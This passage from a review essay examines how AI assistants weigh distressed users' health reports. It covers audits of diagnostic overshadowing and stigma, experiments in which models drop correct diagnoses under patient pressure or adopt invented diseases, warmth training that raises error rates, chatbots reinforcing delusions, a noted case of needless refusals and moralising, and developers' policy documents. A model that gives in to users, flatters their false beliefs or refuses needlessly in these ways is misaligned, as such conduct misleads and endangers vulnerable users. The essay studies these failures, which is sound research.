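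The vague cases had no single correct answer, so this audit shows that the models were inconsistent but not which patients they misjudged. The cases were also written as a clinician's notes about a patient.

### Overshadowing by a past trauma

*Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) directly tested four models for overshadowing and compared them with 232 mental health professionals. It used two invented patients, one with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one with a substance use disorder. In some versions, the patient had also been in a serious car accident or been sexually assaulted, always after the original symptoms began. No version contained enough to justify diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The models and professionals rated how likely each diagnosis was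 on a scale from 1 to 7.

When the OCD patient had no trauma, all four models rated PTSD at about 1. When the patient had been sexually assaulted, the ratings rose to between 5.1 and 6.0. Some increase is reasonable, since trauma causes PTSD, but a rating of 6 is hard to justify for someone without the symptoms. The models still rated OCD close to 7.

The researchers also made the models choose a single diagnosis. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose correctly every time. Llama chose PTSD for the OCD patient 37.5% of the time, and it made this mistake only when the case included a sexual assault. Overall, the models were significantly more accurate than the professionals on the OCD cases, and on the substance use cases that involved sexual assault.

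This is the best evidence here that a model can be less prone to overshadowing than the people it might stand in for. Three of the four models already passed the forced choice when the researchers queried them in January 2025. But an assistant in a chat can raise whatever seems likely instead of choosing one diagnosis, and if a user asks for help with compulsive hand-washing and mentions an assault, the conversation may turn to the assault.

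The labels in this experiment were events in the patient's life rather than diagnoses, and the models assessed a written case. A patient who tells an assistant "I've had these rituals since I was twelve, long before the assault" is testifying about which came first, but nobody tested how much weight the models would give that sentence.

### People who cope well

A person's strengths can also count against their report. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models transcripts of interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences. Clinicians had separately assessed each person for psychiatric disorders. The models had to classify each person as having or not having a given disorder and write a short explanation.

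Zhu and colleagues examined the explanations GPT-4.1 Mini wrote for people who had a disorder, to find out whether the model failed to detect symptoms when it missed a disorder, or detected them but gave more weight to other information. For anxiety and PTSD, the explanations contained more symptom words when the model missed the disorder than when it identified it. When it missed anxiety, the explanations also included more about how well the person was coping, how much support they had, or how they were managing at work.

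If that reflects how the model decided, it may take a user less seriously for adding the second half of "I have nightmares every night, but I'm still getting to work." People with long illnesses often become good at coping, so this would affect many of the people doctors already underestimate.

But this wasn't a counterfactual audit, and there are more innocent explanations. A model may produce the answer "no" first and then mention coping because it is an obvious justification. The researchers counted keywords, so an explanation that listed nightmares and flashbacks only to say they were absent might have scored highly for symptoms. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The test would be to remove the sentence about getting to work from the transcript and see whether the answer changes.

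The models weren't very good at the task. GPT-4.1 Mini was right about depression 86% of the time, but only 14.6% of the people had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 85%.

### Patients, caregivers and clinicians

An assistant could also treat the same information differently because a patient supplied it. Flathers and colleagues wrote each of 19 psychiatric cases from three perspectives: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and the person describing themselves. They asked 41 models for recommendations and collected 35,055 replies.

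The advice depended on who was asking. The models told caregivers and patients to consult a professional in 95% of replies, and clinicians in 66%, which is unsurprising because clinicians are professionals themselves. Replies about binge-eating disorder also differed in how often they mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to caregivers and 18% of replies to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models mentioned it every time to clinicians and never to patients.

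The two versions differed in more than the speaker. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, but the patient's version did so in only seven. The clinician wrote in the clipped style of a medical chart, while the patient typed quickly, with misspellings and missing apostrophes. A model might hold back the drug because the diagnosis was less certain. That would be sensible, because lisdexamfetamine carries significant risks for people with anorexia, bulimia or bipolar disorder, and someone with bulimia might describe their eating in similar words.

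Two other results suggest that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. When patients asked specifically whether the model would recommend any medications, 79% of replies named the drug. And when Flathers and colleagues had the models score a long list of drugs for each case, the models that had never mentioned the drug to patients unprompted gave it about the same score for patients as for clinicians (2.2 and 2.0, on a scale from −3 to 3). Seeing the name on a list may have helped, but the patient's description evidently gave these models enough information to rate the drug as suitable.

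So the models seem to have believed the patients while telling them less. Leaving out doses is reasonable, since patients can't prescribe for themselves, but a patient who never hears that an approved drug exists can't ask their doctor about it. Telling patients less is closer to the participatory prejudice that Kidd and Carel describe than to disbelief, and patients can easily get the missing information if they know what to ask.

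*MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, found that models performed much worse when they worked from patients' own accounts than from professional summaries. The paper attributes the drop to missing information. A professional selects what matters for a diagnosis, while a patient may leave out something important without realising it. An assistant could get some of the missing information by asking.

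The way people write may itself affect the advice they get. Flathers and colleagues cite research in which tone, syntax and demographic markers changed a model's treatment recommendations. People in pain or panic seldom write tidily, so an assistant that gives worse advice to people who write messily would disadvantage distressed users even if they never mentioned a diagnosis.

People also reveal who they are indirectly, and a model may react differently to a hint than to a statement. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and asked it to match each one to women, men or, as a check, basketball. The model generally leaned towards women. When it had to choose between first names such as Olivia and Travis, its answers were more evenly split between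 the genders, or closer to the proportions found in clinics. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the words "women" and "men" may trigger the model's training against bias and cause it to overcorrect.

Matching symptoms to names is very different from giving advice, but the result suggests that audits may miss bias when they put a label in its own sentence. A model might respond more carefully to "I have bipolar disorder" than to "I forgot my lithium yesterday".

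### Attitudes towards mental illness

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) varied the psychiatric condition in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They gave five models short descriptions of people with schizophrenia, alcohol dependence, depression or only everyday troubles, and asked questions from an American survey about stigma. The questions covered whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person, have them as a neighbour or have them marry into the family, and whether the person was likely to be violent.

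GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time, even though the models' instructions were based on good clinical practice and warned them not to stigmatise. Larger models were not reliably better. Most models were harsher about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression, and none showed stigma towards the people with everyday troubles.

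These models are old now, but the problem may persist. Goel and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which Dutta and colleagues asked models to justify harmful stereotypes about people with mental illness. The models gave discriminatory answers that common moderation systems can miss.

Stigma is different from disbelief, though. Someone might not want a heavy drinker to marry into the family and still believe him when he says his chest hurts. Asking a language model whether it would accept someone as an in-law is also an indirect way to find out how it treats users, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict other behaviour. The person they described as having depression also had symptoms that the person with everyday troubles did not, so the label wasn't the only difference. The experiment gives a reason to suspect that a diagnosis would lower a model's trust in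 a user, but it didn't measure trust.

### The audit that is missing

None of these experiments adds a psychiatric diagnosis or a named chronic illness to a user's own report of a physical symptom. Other researchers may have done this, but the gap is striking because the literature has covered race, religion, sex, sexuality, income and immigration. Goel and colleagues came closest with "I'm disabled", which could refer to many different conditions. They also cite work by Wohn and colleagues with autistic users, in which stereotypes about autism shaped a model's advice, but that work examined advice in general, not whether the model treated a report of illness as credible.

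The clinical evidence therefore has no direct counterpart for assistants. Nurses estimated a lower probability of heart attack when the patient took medication for schizophrenia, but we don't know whether a current model would do the same for schizophrenia, panic disorder, lupus or ME/CFS.

The existing audits do suggest where to look. A user with panic disorder who reports chest pain has a lot in common with Wong's 25-year-old woman. In both cases, a familiar diagnosis really is more common in the speaker's group and points towards slower care. The label could have a large effect, and there would be a true statistic to defend it. It would be much harder to excuse less urgent advice to someone with schizophrenia and a sudden severe headache, as Elyn Saks had.

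As with the experiments on doctors, researchers would have to vary the user's own evidence as well as the label, for instance by adding or removing "this is different from my panic attacks". Wong has published the code and prompts for the headache experiment, so adapting them would not take long.

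## Experiments in which assistants believe the user too readily

The audits of first replies compared responses to the same complaint from different speakers. Other researchers keep the symptoms the same and change what the patient thinks is causing them. Models in these experiments often drop a correct answer when a user objects to it, which is the strongest evidence against treating disbelief as the main problem.

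People can die when assistants believe them too readily. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI system convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make things worse. The system had misdescribed a study it cited, and Riley's son got two of the study's authors to contradict its account. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

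### A patient with the wrong diagnosis

To measure how easily patients can sway a model, Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote 1,391 medical cases as first-person accounts. They took 527 from licensing exam questions and 864 from a harder collection of case reports. Nine models played the doctor, and each began by ranking its five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played the patient for three more messages, pressing a belief about the diagnosis without adding any symptoms or test results.

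The patient believed in one of five diagnoses: the correct one, a plausible wrong one, a real disease unrelated to the symptoms, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The patient also had one of six personas. Four argued for the belief: an anxious person who had been reading online, someone too frightened to accept the model's diagnosis, someone who said other AI systems disagreed, and someone who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. The other two were controls: one asked only practical questions, and the other said only that something about the diagnosis didn't feel right.

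On average, the models replaced their leading diagnosis with the patient's wrong one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was plausible. In another 19.5% of conversations, they switched to a diagnosis that neither side had started with. Every model's accuracy on the exam questions fell by 11 to 32 percentage points when the patient argued for a plausible wrong answer.

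In one conversation, a glass worker described a year of breathlessness and a chest X-ray typical of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. Gemma-3-27B correctly listed silicosis first, with the highest confidence rating. He said that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. Gemma moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list and kept it there. It also added the name of a real lung disease in brackets, so it may have treated the invented name as a synonym.

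The two free consumer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while Gemma did so half the time.

The patients were simulated and used more medical vocabulary than most people would. The models also had to rank diagnoses, whereas a chat assistant can recommend urgent care without settling on one. The percentages therefore measure how models respond to this kind of pressure, not how often real users get bad advice.

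### The patient whom doctors had dismissed

The persona with a rare disease and a history of dismissal was by far the most persuasive. Models adopted this patient's wrong diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations on average. Llama-3.1-8B did so most often (71.1%) and Claude Sonnet 5 least often (9.3%). The other three personas that argued for a diagnosis succeeded between 12.6% and 21.9% of the time. Without the dismissed patient, the overall rate would fall from 23.2% to about 17%.

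This complicates efforts to make assistants take dismissed patients more seriously. Many of the people with lupus whom Sloan and colleagues surveyed had a similar history, and their illness was real. The simulated patient told the same story about a disease they didn't have, and the models often believed both the story and that the patient had the disease.

We can't tell how much of the effect came from the history of dismissal, though. In the script, this patient also described months of research, argued that statistics about common diseases didn't apply to them, cited outside support, and had been ill for a long time. Manoranjan and colleagues count none of this as new clinical information, but the length of an illness can matter to a diagnosis. If the original case described three days of fever, a model might reasonably reconsider its diagnosis when told that the patient had been ill for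 months.

A history of being dismissed by doctors is also weak evidence for any particular disease. The doctors may have stopped looking too soon, which is a reason to investigate further, but the history doesn't show what they would have found. A developer who reacted to this result by training models to be wary of people who say doctors dismissed them would wrong these people again in the same way.

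### When the patient was right

On the exam questions, patients who named the correct diagnosis moved Claude Sonnet 5 from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of conversations. Llama-3.1-8B made the same correction in 51.9%, and the other models fell in between. When the patient was wrong, the models reached the right answer in only 0.9% of conversations.

Part of that range comes from how often each model's first answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong at first about 40% of the time, and a patient who was right corrected it in roughly one in six of those cases. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong at first about 71% of the time, and a patient who was right corrected it in nearly three in four of those cases. But Llama adopted plausible wrong diagnoses almost as often as correct ones, with a gap of only 4.9 percentage points, so its corrections are weak evidence of how well it weighed what the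 patient said.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest model for mistaken patients to sway, but it also seldom accepted corrections. Its remaining errors were probably on the hardest cases, and strict scoring may have marked some vaguer answers as wrong. Still, low sycophancy does not prove that a model gives patients' statements proper weight, because a model that ignored them completely would never adopt a patient's mistake.

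Even in conversations where the patient held the right diagnosis, every model that began with that diagnosis abandoned it at least 23% of the time. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that the scripts caused this, because some personas argued against whatever the model had said, even when it matched their own belief.

### Whether giving in counts as believing

The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average when the patient expressed only vague doubt, compared with about 16% when the patient asked practical questions. The table shows how often each model had changed its leading diagnosis after three messages.

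| Model | Practical questions | Vague doubt | Argues for a plausible wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.8% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5% | 42.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 48.2% | 39.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
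| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 76.4% | 59.5% |

Vague doubt disrupted eight of the nine models more than an argument for a specific wrong diagnosis did. It's hard to call this believing the patient, since a patient who expressed vague doubt claimed only that the model was wrong.

A patient's doubt can be evidence against a diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's leading diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right and the runner-up has a 20% chance. The runner-up should become the leading diagnosis only if patients are more than three times as likely to express doubt when the first diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. A patient's gut feeling about a diagnosis they heard a moment ago is unlikely to be that informative.

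Much of this is therefore better described as giving in. But the content of what patients said still affected the models' answers. Most models were less likely to change their answer when the patient's theory was less plausible, and all but Mistral-7B adopted correct beliefs more often than incorrect ones. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest testing whether a model returns to its original diagnosis once the patient stops pressing. If it did, that would suggest the patient had never persuaded it.

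Whether an assistant overrates what the user knows or simply gives in to disagreement, the user gets the same bad advice, and their word has had more influence than their evidence supports. By that standard, giving in is credibility excess. The distinction matters more to developers, because a model that overrates what patients know about diseases has a different fault from one that drops its answer whenever a user disagrees.

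### Who objects, and with what evidence

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 general medical questions, each paired with a false claim, and ran 1.2 million trials. They varied whether the user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and whether the user cited no source, one fake source or several. They also varied whether the false claim came in the opening question or after the model had answered correctly.

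Models endorsed the false claim 2.53% of the time when the user included it with the question and 6.99% of the time when the user raised it as a challenge. (SycEval, an earlier study using the same collection of questions, found the opposite pattern.) These rates are much lower than those Manoranjan and colleagues found, probably because the questions had settled answers, such as the symptoms of a known disease, and the user objected only once. In the half of trials where the system prompt contained the correct answer, models still gave in to 6.3% of challenges, so ignorance doesn't explain the failures.

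Physicians succeeded in 9.0% of challenges, medical students in 8.2%, nurses in 5.8% and laypeople in 5.1%. It makes some sense to give a doctor more credibility about medicine in general, but much less to give a student more than a nurse. The students' lead over nurses comes mostly from two models, Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-72B, where students succeeded even more often than physicians. Ping and colleagues tested only claims about medical facts, so we don't know whether a doctor's word would also count for more than a patient's on how the patient feels.

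Citing several fake sources in an opening question raised the endorsement rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them in a later challenge lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%.

Two of the models wrote out their reasoning before replying, and this reasoning suggests a possible explanation. When fake sources came in a later challenge, these models spent 24% of their reasoning sentences assessing the user's claim and sources, compared with 18% when everything arrived together. They gave in about 77% of the time when more than 40% of their reasoning went into re-examining their own answer. Ping and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its reply. But if the explanation is right, it may also explain why vague doubt is effective, since it gives a model nothing to check except its own answer.

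If an assistant scrutinizes detailed reasons but not a plain "are you sure?", a user with good reasons might get further by withholding them than by giving them. The sources in this experiment were fake and deserved the scrutiny, so the test would be worth repeating with true evidence.

### Training a model to be warm

Distressed users often want a sympathetic reply, and developers train models to give one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how that training affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies more warmly without changing the content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They compared each trained model with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

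The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the gap grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points.

The warm models also made more errors when the user had expressed no opinion, so most of their extra errors weren't sycophancy. When users stated a wrong belief, the gap in errors grew by roughly four points. The result for sadness is still worrying, because people got worse information when they seemed to need help.

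Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, made the warm models less accurate. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, so a safety test that checked only for refusals would have missed the drop in accuracy.

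The five models are now old, and large developers use more elaborate training. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. An assistant can be kind about a user's theory without agreeing with it. Someone who writes "it's just my panic again" about a new pressure in their chest needs to hear that it may not be panic.

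### Conversations that reinforce delusions

Agreeing with the user is especially dangerous when the user's belief is a delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 simulated scenarios and found that the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on excerpts from the chats of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Each model read up to 20 messages and wrote the next reply, and another model scored that reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Later models did not always do better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%.

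The researchers chose these excerpts because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The scoring agreed with human judgements only about 78% of the time. More importantly, results got worse as the models read more of the conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% after Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. Tests of single replies can miss this decline. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows a person becoming more unwell.

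A model can also recognise that someone is suffering but fail to act on it. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and Varadarajan (2026) paired simulated conversations with delusional users with conversations in which the user was distressed but not delusional. The six models detected distress about equally often in both, but intervened to protect the delusional users up to 4.5 times less often. These failures were associated with the models' growing acceptance of the user's premises, not with their emotional validation. This suggests that an assistant can acknowledge a person's fear without becoming less likely to intervene.

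### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how a belief might grow over a long conversation. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats it as reasonable. The user takes the fluent reply as independent confirmation and becomes more certain. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, which now includes the user's stronger suspicion and the chatbot's own earlier agreement. An isolated user may have nobody else to test the idea on.

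Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. Paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's reply (coefficient 0.45), which in turn predicted paranoia in the user's next message (0.374).

Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, so roughly 17% of any rise in the user's paranoia returns to them through the chatbot. This feedback would fade if the user's paranoia also faded quickly. But if the user would otherwise keep 90% of their paranoia from one message to the next (an invented figure), adding the feedback brings the total to 107%, and the paranoia grows by about 7% with each exchange instead of fading. This calculation leaves out the chatbot's own tendency to repeat itself, which would make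 the growth faster.

The simulation shows that such a loop is possible, but not that it happens to people. No humans took part, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to adopt personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides better evidence from real chat logs. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted these logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

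One proposed remedy is to tell the assistant how delusional the user seems. In simulations for *AI Psychosis* (2026), adding a "delusion score" for the user's latest post to the model's instructions weakened the amplification. But such a score is also a psychiatric label, much like a diagnosis in a patient's notes. It is meant to make the model doubt claims such as the user's theory about the neighbours, but the model might also doubt that the same user's knee hurts. Aquilina and colleagues found that detection was unreliable on the most vulnerable models, so some users could get the label by mistake.

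### Too little belief and too much in the same model

These experiments show that credibility excess is common under pressure, but they don't show that assistants rarely discount what users say. The same assistant could explain away a user's calm first report, then drop its explanation as soon as the user insists.

Qwen3.5-9B comes closest to showing both faults. In the audit by Goel and colleagues, it was one of the two models that most often blamed a writer's identity for their distress. In the diagnosis experiment, it changed its answer in response to vague doubt 48% of the time. However, these tasks were very different, and it had the lowest rate of sycophantic behaviour in *DelusionEval*. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to almost every objection but showed little or no tendency to blame people's identities, so the two faults don't have to occur together.

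Claude Sonnet 5 was inconsistent within a single experiment. It rarely accepted a correct diagnosis from the patient, but it changed its own diagnosis in nearly half the conversations in which the patient expressed only vague doubt. It may have been right to give the patient's diagnosis little weight, since no new evidence came with it, but then it should have given even less weight to an objection that offered no diagnosis at all.

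An assistant can also believe a user too readily and neglect their distress in the same reply. The models in Aquilina and colleagues' study accepted too much of what delusional users said about the world and did too little about their distress. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, one reviewer noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in a single sentence.

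Other findings suggest that users often don't have to insist. For every model except Gemma-3-27B, at least 70% of changes in diagnosis came at the patient's first objection. Older models often accepted a wrong theory without any argument. In *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications*, Ziaei and Schmidgall (2023) added a sentence to each of 400 exam questions saying that the patient was convinced of a wrong answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 53% to 37%, and two other models did similarly badly, while GPT-4's fell only from 75% to 73%.

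The main gap is that none of these experiments begins with an assistant discounting a symptom. In a proper test of the idea, an assistant would attribute a user's new chest pain to panic, and the user would reply, "No, this is different from my panic attacks." Researchers could then compare the effect of that reply with that of a vague "Are you sure?"

### Users who do not push back

If an assistant both discounts first reports and gives in to objections, the quality of its advice will depend partly on whether the user is willing to argue. Suppose it wrongly attributes chest pain to panic for 30 out of every 100 users, and an objection changes its answer 65% of the time, the average for vague doubt. If all 30 object, about ten are left with the wrong explanation, compared with all 30 if nobody objects. But an objection would be just as likely to change a correct answer for a user who really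 was having a panic attack, so arguing more is not a reliable way to get better advice.

People with a history of being dismissed may be among the least likely to object. Some of the lupus patients in Sloan and colleagues' survey had learned to underplay their symptoms. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites research in which women stopped seeking help after dismissive replies from family doctors. It also cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practice, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. The persona that swayed the models most often was someone whom doctors had dismissed and who kept arguing, but a person with the same history who had given up arguing would be left with the assistant's first answer.

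People may find it easier to speak up to software. In another study cited there, people who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than people who thought a human was involved. But contradicting an assistant that has just given a confident explanation may be harder than telling an interviewer something personal.

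## What developers' documents and conversation logs show

Companies that make AI assistants can see what real users write, whereas researchers who run experiments on assistants usually have to invent patients. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of what they found in users' conversations, along with rules they give their models and results of tests they run. These documents show what the companies look for, but they are weaker evidence of how assistants treat distressed users, because each company evaluates its own product and decides what to publish.

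### How many users show signs of distress

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve. The estimates also leave out users who are in pain or frightened by a new symptom but show none of these signs.

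OpenAI points out that signs this rare are hard to detect without false alarms. Suppose that 700 in a million users are psychotic or manic, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 0.5% of everyone else (both rates are invented). It would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 5,000, so about eight in nine flags would be mistakes. OpenAI raises this as a problem for its statistics, but the mistakes matter more to users when a flag changes the reply they get.

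OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

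Emotional topics are a much wider category than psychosis. A system that switches models for emotional topics could answer a user who describes chest pain in a panic with a different model than a user who describes the same pain calmly. The model that answers the panicked user may well be better, since OpenAI chose it to take extra care, but the system would have switched because of the user's emotion rather than the symptom.

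In May 2026, OpenAI described another feature, "safety summaries", which carry earlier signs of self-harm or harm to others forward for the model to take into account. This could help a user whose risk becomes clear only over several messages. But the wording of a summary could also affect later replies, which is the risk that Goddu and colleagues found in medical notes. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but the summaries matter most to people whose chats contained a warning sign.

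### The replies OpenAI wants

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and uses them to train and test its models. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported this work in 2025, for example by writing ideal replies or rating replies from different models. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to make four goals more explicit: supporting users' real-world relationships, not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, responding safely and with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and noticing indirect signs of suicide risk.

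None of these four goals addresses the risk of believing a user too little. The meaning of "ungrounded" matters a lot because the model usually has only the user's account to go on. The young man in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader would have sounded ungrounded to almost anyone.

OpenAI's sample reply is more careful than the goal might suggest. A user writes that aircraft are hovering over the house, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, but allows that the user may have seen something unusual in the sky. It acknowledges the fear and suggests that stress can make people feel targeted, which is a reasonable suggestion because the user had just mentioned being very stressed. It asks what feels most frightening, but not when all this began or whether the user has started a new drug or stopped sleeping. The answers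 to those questions could matter to a doctor.

The table shows how OpenAI scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5. "Compliant" means that a reply followed OpenAI's guides.

| Area | Compliant on difficult test cases, earlier GPT-5 | Compliant, October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
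| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% |

*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a critical commentary on these results, suggests that the jump from 27% to 92% looks like overfitting, meaning that the model learned the test better than the skill. OpenAI's other figures partly support this. Non-compliant replies on the psychosis test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. But on the suicide test they fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, which is close to the estimate for real use. If the model did overfit, it did so more in some areas than in others.

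Another objection in the commentary, that the scores don't show whether the desired behaviour is right, is harder to answer. Clinicians judging whether replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A model could follow OpenAI's guides almost perfectly and still give replies that many clinicians would reject.

### The tone of GPT-5.2 Instant

In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), the release note for a new default model, OpenAI admitted that the previous one, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer needless refusals, less moralising before an answer, and fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

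This is the clearest admission by a developer of something close to unsupported attribution. If a user reports a heavy pressure in the chest and the reply begins "Stop. Take a breath.", the model treats the user as panicking before it addresses the symptom.

OpenAI's examples are milder. When one user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them that they weren't broken, though they hadn't suggested they were. OpenAI calls this line unhelpful. The new model's reply drops it but still tells the user that their situation is not a personal failure, and lists what they want from a relationship, including depth and respect. It also mentions that the user is about to move to New York, so the model may have drawn on earlier chats. If so, its description of the user may have had some basis.

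OpenAI says it acted on user feedback, but it doesn't report how often the old model made these assumptions or how much the new one improved, although the same release note gives the reduction in factual errors to a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI also doesn't explain where the tone came from. Its training on distress is an obvious possible source. The sample reply about the aircraft also includes breathing exercises and reassures the user that they aren't "crazy", but that user was terrified, and a similar style isn't evidence of a common cause.

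### Claude's instructions on psychosis and disagreement

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps in *System Prompts*, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026). Both cover users who show signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality" without realising it. Under both prompts, Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, share its concerns openly, and watch for problems that emerge only as the conversation develops. It should also not mistake reasonable disagreement for detachment from reality.

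The September prompt, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), keeps these rules and adds that Claude can validate emotions without validating false beliefs.

The sentence about disagreement matters because a model checking for psychosis could otherwise treat a user's objection as another symptom. Slack and Barclay worry about the same mistake when people deny being depressed. But the model still has to judge which disagreements are reasonable, and true claims can sound unreasonable. The sentence also covers only detachment from reality, so it wouldn't help a user who objects that their chest pain isn't anxiety.

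Other rules changed between February and September:

| Instruction to Claude | Sonnet 4.6, February | Opus 4.7, April | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't mistake reasonable disagreement for detachment from reality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid safety-assessment questions in a suspected crisis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Don't validate reluctance to seek professional help | Yes | No | Only after a bad experience of care |
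| Don't name a mental health diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid claims about the user's mental state or motives | No | No | Yes |

The prompts are for different models, so some of these changes may correct one model's habits rather than reflect a new policy. Still, the change on safety questions could matter a great deal to users. Goel and colleagues' clinician-written instructions required models to ask people in the greatest danger whether they were safe, while in its earlier prompts, Anthropic told Claude not to ask such questions. An assistant that can't ask whether a user is safe has to guess, and its guess may depend on what kind of person the user seems to be.

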